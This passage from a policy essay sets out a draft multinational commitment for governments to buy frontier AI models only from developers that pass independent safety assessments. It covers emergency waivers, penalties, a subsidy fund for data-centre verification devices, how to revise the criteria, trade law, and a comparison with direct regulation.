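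The developer has 30 days to satisfy the assessor. If it fails, the members stop placing new orders but keep existing services for up to six months to give offices time to switch. A developer that deceived the assessor, or whose model poses an immediate danger, loses its certificate at once. It may appeal to independent arbitrators, but the members don't have to buy from it during the appeal.

In an emergency, a member may buy for 90 days from a developer that doesn't qualify, and may extend this once if four members agree. Cyber defence is the most likely reason for such a waiver. Within a week of the American export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts called for the government to lift it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. To prevent waivers from becoming routine, the draft limits them to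 5 percent of a member's yearly share, or $10 million for a member that owes $200 million a year.

Waivers only partly answer the objection that a floor could deprive governments of the best models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) warns that countries that limit their use of frontier systems could fall behind economically and militarily. RUSI considers models close to the frontier good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, but not for certain military tasks. The draft therefore exempts defence and intelligence from the floor at first. If a developer with a large lead still refused to qualify, civilian agencies would soon use up their waivers and ask for more, and the floor would probably collapse.

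A member that buys from a non-qualifying developer without a waiver pays 25 percent of the contract's value to the qualifying developers. On a $40 million order it would owe $10 million, which cancels the saving if a qualifying developer had offered the same service for $50 million. Qualifying developers can enforce the payment under their contracts. The member also loses its vote and its access to confidential assessments until it pays, in line with the Brookings principle that access to shared resources should depend on contributions.

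### A cheaper alternative: a top-up fund for safety tools

The governments could instead use an AMC to bring safety tools to market and leave their ministries free to buy any model. Suppose they want a device that lets an outsider confirm whether a data centre is training a model or only running one. They publish a specification and offer to pay $6 million of the $10 million price for each of the first 20 data centres that install the device, which caps their spending at $120 million.

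This commitment is much closer to the vaccine AMC than a promise to buy whole models would be, because the product is not yet on sale and newcomers can compete to supply it. The data centre's owner pays $4 million, so it will refuse a device that damages its machines. But it may accept one that is easy to fool, so an independent laboratory has to try to fool the device before the fund pays.

A top-up would work badly for audits, which the governments should arrange and pay for in full so that developers can't pick lenient auditors.

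The fund would also find few suppliers. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on tools for verifying international AI agreements, and total spending so far is under £15 million. tomsmilton runs a company in the field and is arguing for more investment, but the field would be tiny even if the true figures were several times higher. Groups this small would also need push funding, such as Britain's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Delaney adds that prizes discourage teams from sharing early results, which would be a particular loss in such a small field.

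The fund's main weakness is that developers can ignore it. It makes a tool cheaper, but a developer that doesn't want outsiders to see its data centres still has no reason to buy one. Exclusive purchasing gives that developer a reason. The fund could therefore run first, paying until at least two suppliers sell a device that passes the laboratory's tests. The joint body would then add the device to the criteria for selling models. The fund should come first because it is cheap and pays nothing if no supplier delivers.

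### How to revise the criteria without breaking the promise

Criteria for assessing AI go out of date quickly. By June 2026, METR's hardest software tasks were no longer hard enough to establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. Developers' safety rules have changed too. In September 2023, companies began to publish safety frameworks describing how they will test their models for severe risks and respond to the results. By December 2025, Anthropic's was at version 2.2, OpenAI's at version 2 and Google DeepMind's at version 3.0. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. All twelve provided for their own revision, and eight included conditions under which the company would halt development.

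In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the three leading developers have each walked back or worked around their safety commitments over the past two years, but gives no details.

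Developers sometimes improve their frameworks as they learn more about the risks. But if an AMC only required developers to follow their own frameworks, a developer could lower its standard by weakening its framework. The draft certificate therefore names the version of the framework that the assessor examined, and weakening the framework triggers a review.

If the criteria never change, careless developers eventually learn to pass the same tests as careful ones, and the governments then pay as much as before for no extra safety.

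But if governments can change the criteria whenever they like, the hold-up problem returns. Suppose a developer spends $100 million to qualify, expecting the commitment to bring it $40 million in profit each year for four years, for a net gain of $60 million. After a year, the governments add a requirement that costs $90 million to meet. The developer complies because the three remaining years are worth $120 million, but it loses $30 million overall. A developer that put the chance of such a change above two-thirds would not have tried to qualify.

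If reviews are scheduled, for instance once a year, developers know when to expect changes. But a test could become useless a month after one review and stay in use until the next, and a developer might rush out a model just before stricter rules take effect.

Governments can also announce how the criteria will tighten. They might require protection against criminal gangs in the first year and against state agencies' routine operations by the third. This works well for security, because a developer may need years to rebuild its data centres and wants to know the final standard before it starts. It does not help with dangers nobody foresaw.

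An expert committee can act within weeks, but anyone who has to invest first will worry about its discretion. A committee for AI would also have much more to do than the vaccine AMC's committee, which dealt with a product that barely changed. The draft lets the committee replace test questions at any time, as long as the new test is about as hard as the old one. The committee can check this by giving both tests to the same older models. It also answers developers' questions about the criteria in writing before they invest, and assessors are bound by those answers.

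Governments can protect signed contracts from later changes to the criteria by tying each contract to a numbered version, like the versions of Frontier's measurement protocols. Long protection would leave ministries using AI models that had passed obsolete tests, so the draft limits it to 18 months.

No single method is enough, so the draft uses each for a different kind of change:

| What changes | How it changes | Notice to developers |
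|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The committee replaces them at equal difficulty | None |
| Security level | It rises on a timetable in the original agreement | Up to three years |
| Abilities tested and pass marks | The members vote after a yearly review | 12 months |
| Response to a newly discovered serious danger | The committee acts at once, and the members vote within 60 days | None |

Existing contracts keep their old terms for up to 18 months, except where the questions change or a serious danger appears. An urgent change could still impose the $90 million cost in the example, so the members refund two-thirds of any spending that such a change forces on a qualifying developer. The developer would then pay $30 million and still have a net gain of $30 million over the four years. The refund also discourages governments from calling every change urgent.

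### Different rules in Washington and trade law

The allies' criteria may differ from Washington's, and how much this matters depends on which criteria differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about whether EU rules will affect AI models sold elsewhere. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documents only to its European customers. The other replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

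Developers could easily satisfy two sets of disclosure rules, but two sets of training requirements would be expensive and might conflict. The draft therefore does not specify how a developer must train its models or which lawful uses the developer must forbid. Under the draft, American test results count if the joint body can see the methods and the full findings. The US government's tests of hacking ability are classified, so the allies would probably have to repeat them.

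Trade rules, including the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement and the EU's own rules, also restrict discrimination against some foreign suppliers. Brookings wants governments to make full use of the security exceptions, but warns that these don't give blanket permission for protectionism. A commitment based on testing and security should be easier to defend than one based on nationality, provided that any developer may apply, including a Chinese one that admits the assessors. The members would still need legal advice on whether the top-up counts as a subsidy.

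### Whether regulation would do the job better

A law could require the same tests of every frontier AI developer, including those that sell nothing to governments, without paying any of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing models. The paper recommends purchasing conditions as a starting point but says they probably could not fully deal with the risks, however strict they were. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants mandatory standards enforced by a government agency.

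Some developers also support regulation. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for governments to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that independent assessors judge too dangerous. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says that representative governments should decide how society manages these risks. Companies may prefer rules they helped to write, but their support at least weakens the argument that regulation is politically impossible.

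*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost when the model makes a harmful mistake. The developer can reduce such mistakes by collecting more safety data, and can then charge more for the model. But it has to bargain over the price and keeps only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. A compulsory minimum raises investment, but a very strict one cuts profits and may drive the developer out of the market.

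Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak regulation can backfire. That model has only one business customer and does not directly represent competition or bargaining. Tsoy's own model covers everyday errors, such as toxic language and bad advice, and excludes catastrophes. It supports minimum standards in general, but governments can't use it to decide how strict to be about the dangers an AMC would mainly address.

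The best argument for purchasing is that the six members don't govern most of the companies they want to influence. Schwab and colleagues studied AI rules in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the public bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on the results. Such a country could still ban a model from its market, but its own businesses would then lose the model too. Refusing to buy the model for government offices is a smaller step and a more believable threat.

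Regulation would face the same practical difficulties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a developer's proposed framework is far less detailed on measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors than on overriding state laws. A regulator and an AMC would both need methods, thresholds and assessors. A purchasing programme could pay to develop them while legislators are still debating, and a regulator could later take them over.

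It is uncertain whether purchasing conditions or separate AI laws would last longer. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) asserts that purchasing conditions better survive changes of government, but the American policy of buying low-carbon steel and cement did not survive one. A law is usually harder to repeal than a purchasing order, though a supplier can enforce a signed contract.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a stronger proposal, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international body had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This would affect even developers that never deal with governments, since they all need chips. But it would build on existing export controls, so it would depend heavily on the US government.

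Regulation is the better tool for a government that has the leading developers within its borders and the votes to pass a law. The other allies can make a purchasing commitment without waiting for the United States to regulate. Under the draft, the joint body therefore stops paying a top-up for a criterion once the developer's home country makes it compulsory and enforces it. The joint body then accepts the regulator's finding as proof that the developer meets the criterion. The commitment ends after four years unless the members renew it, and they must decide a year in advance so that developers know whether to keep investing.
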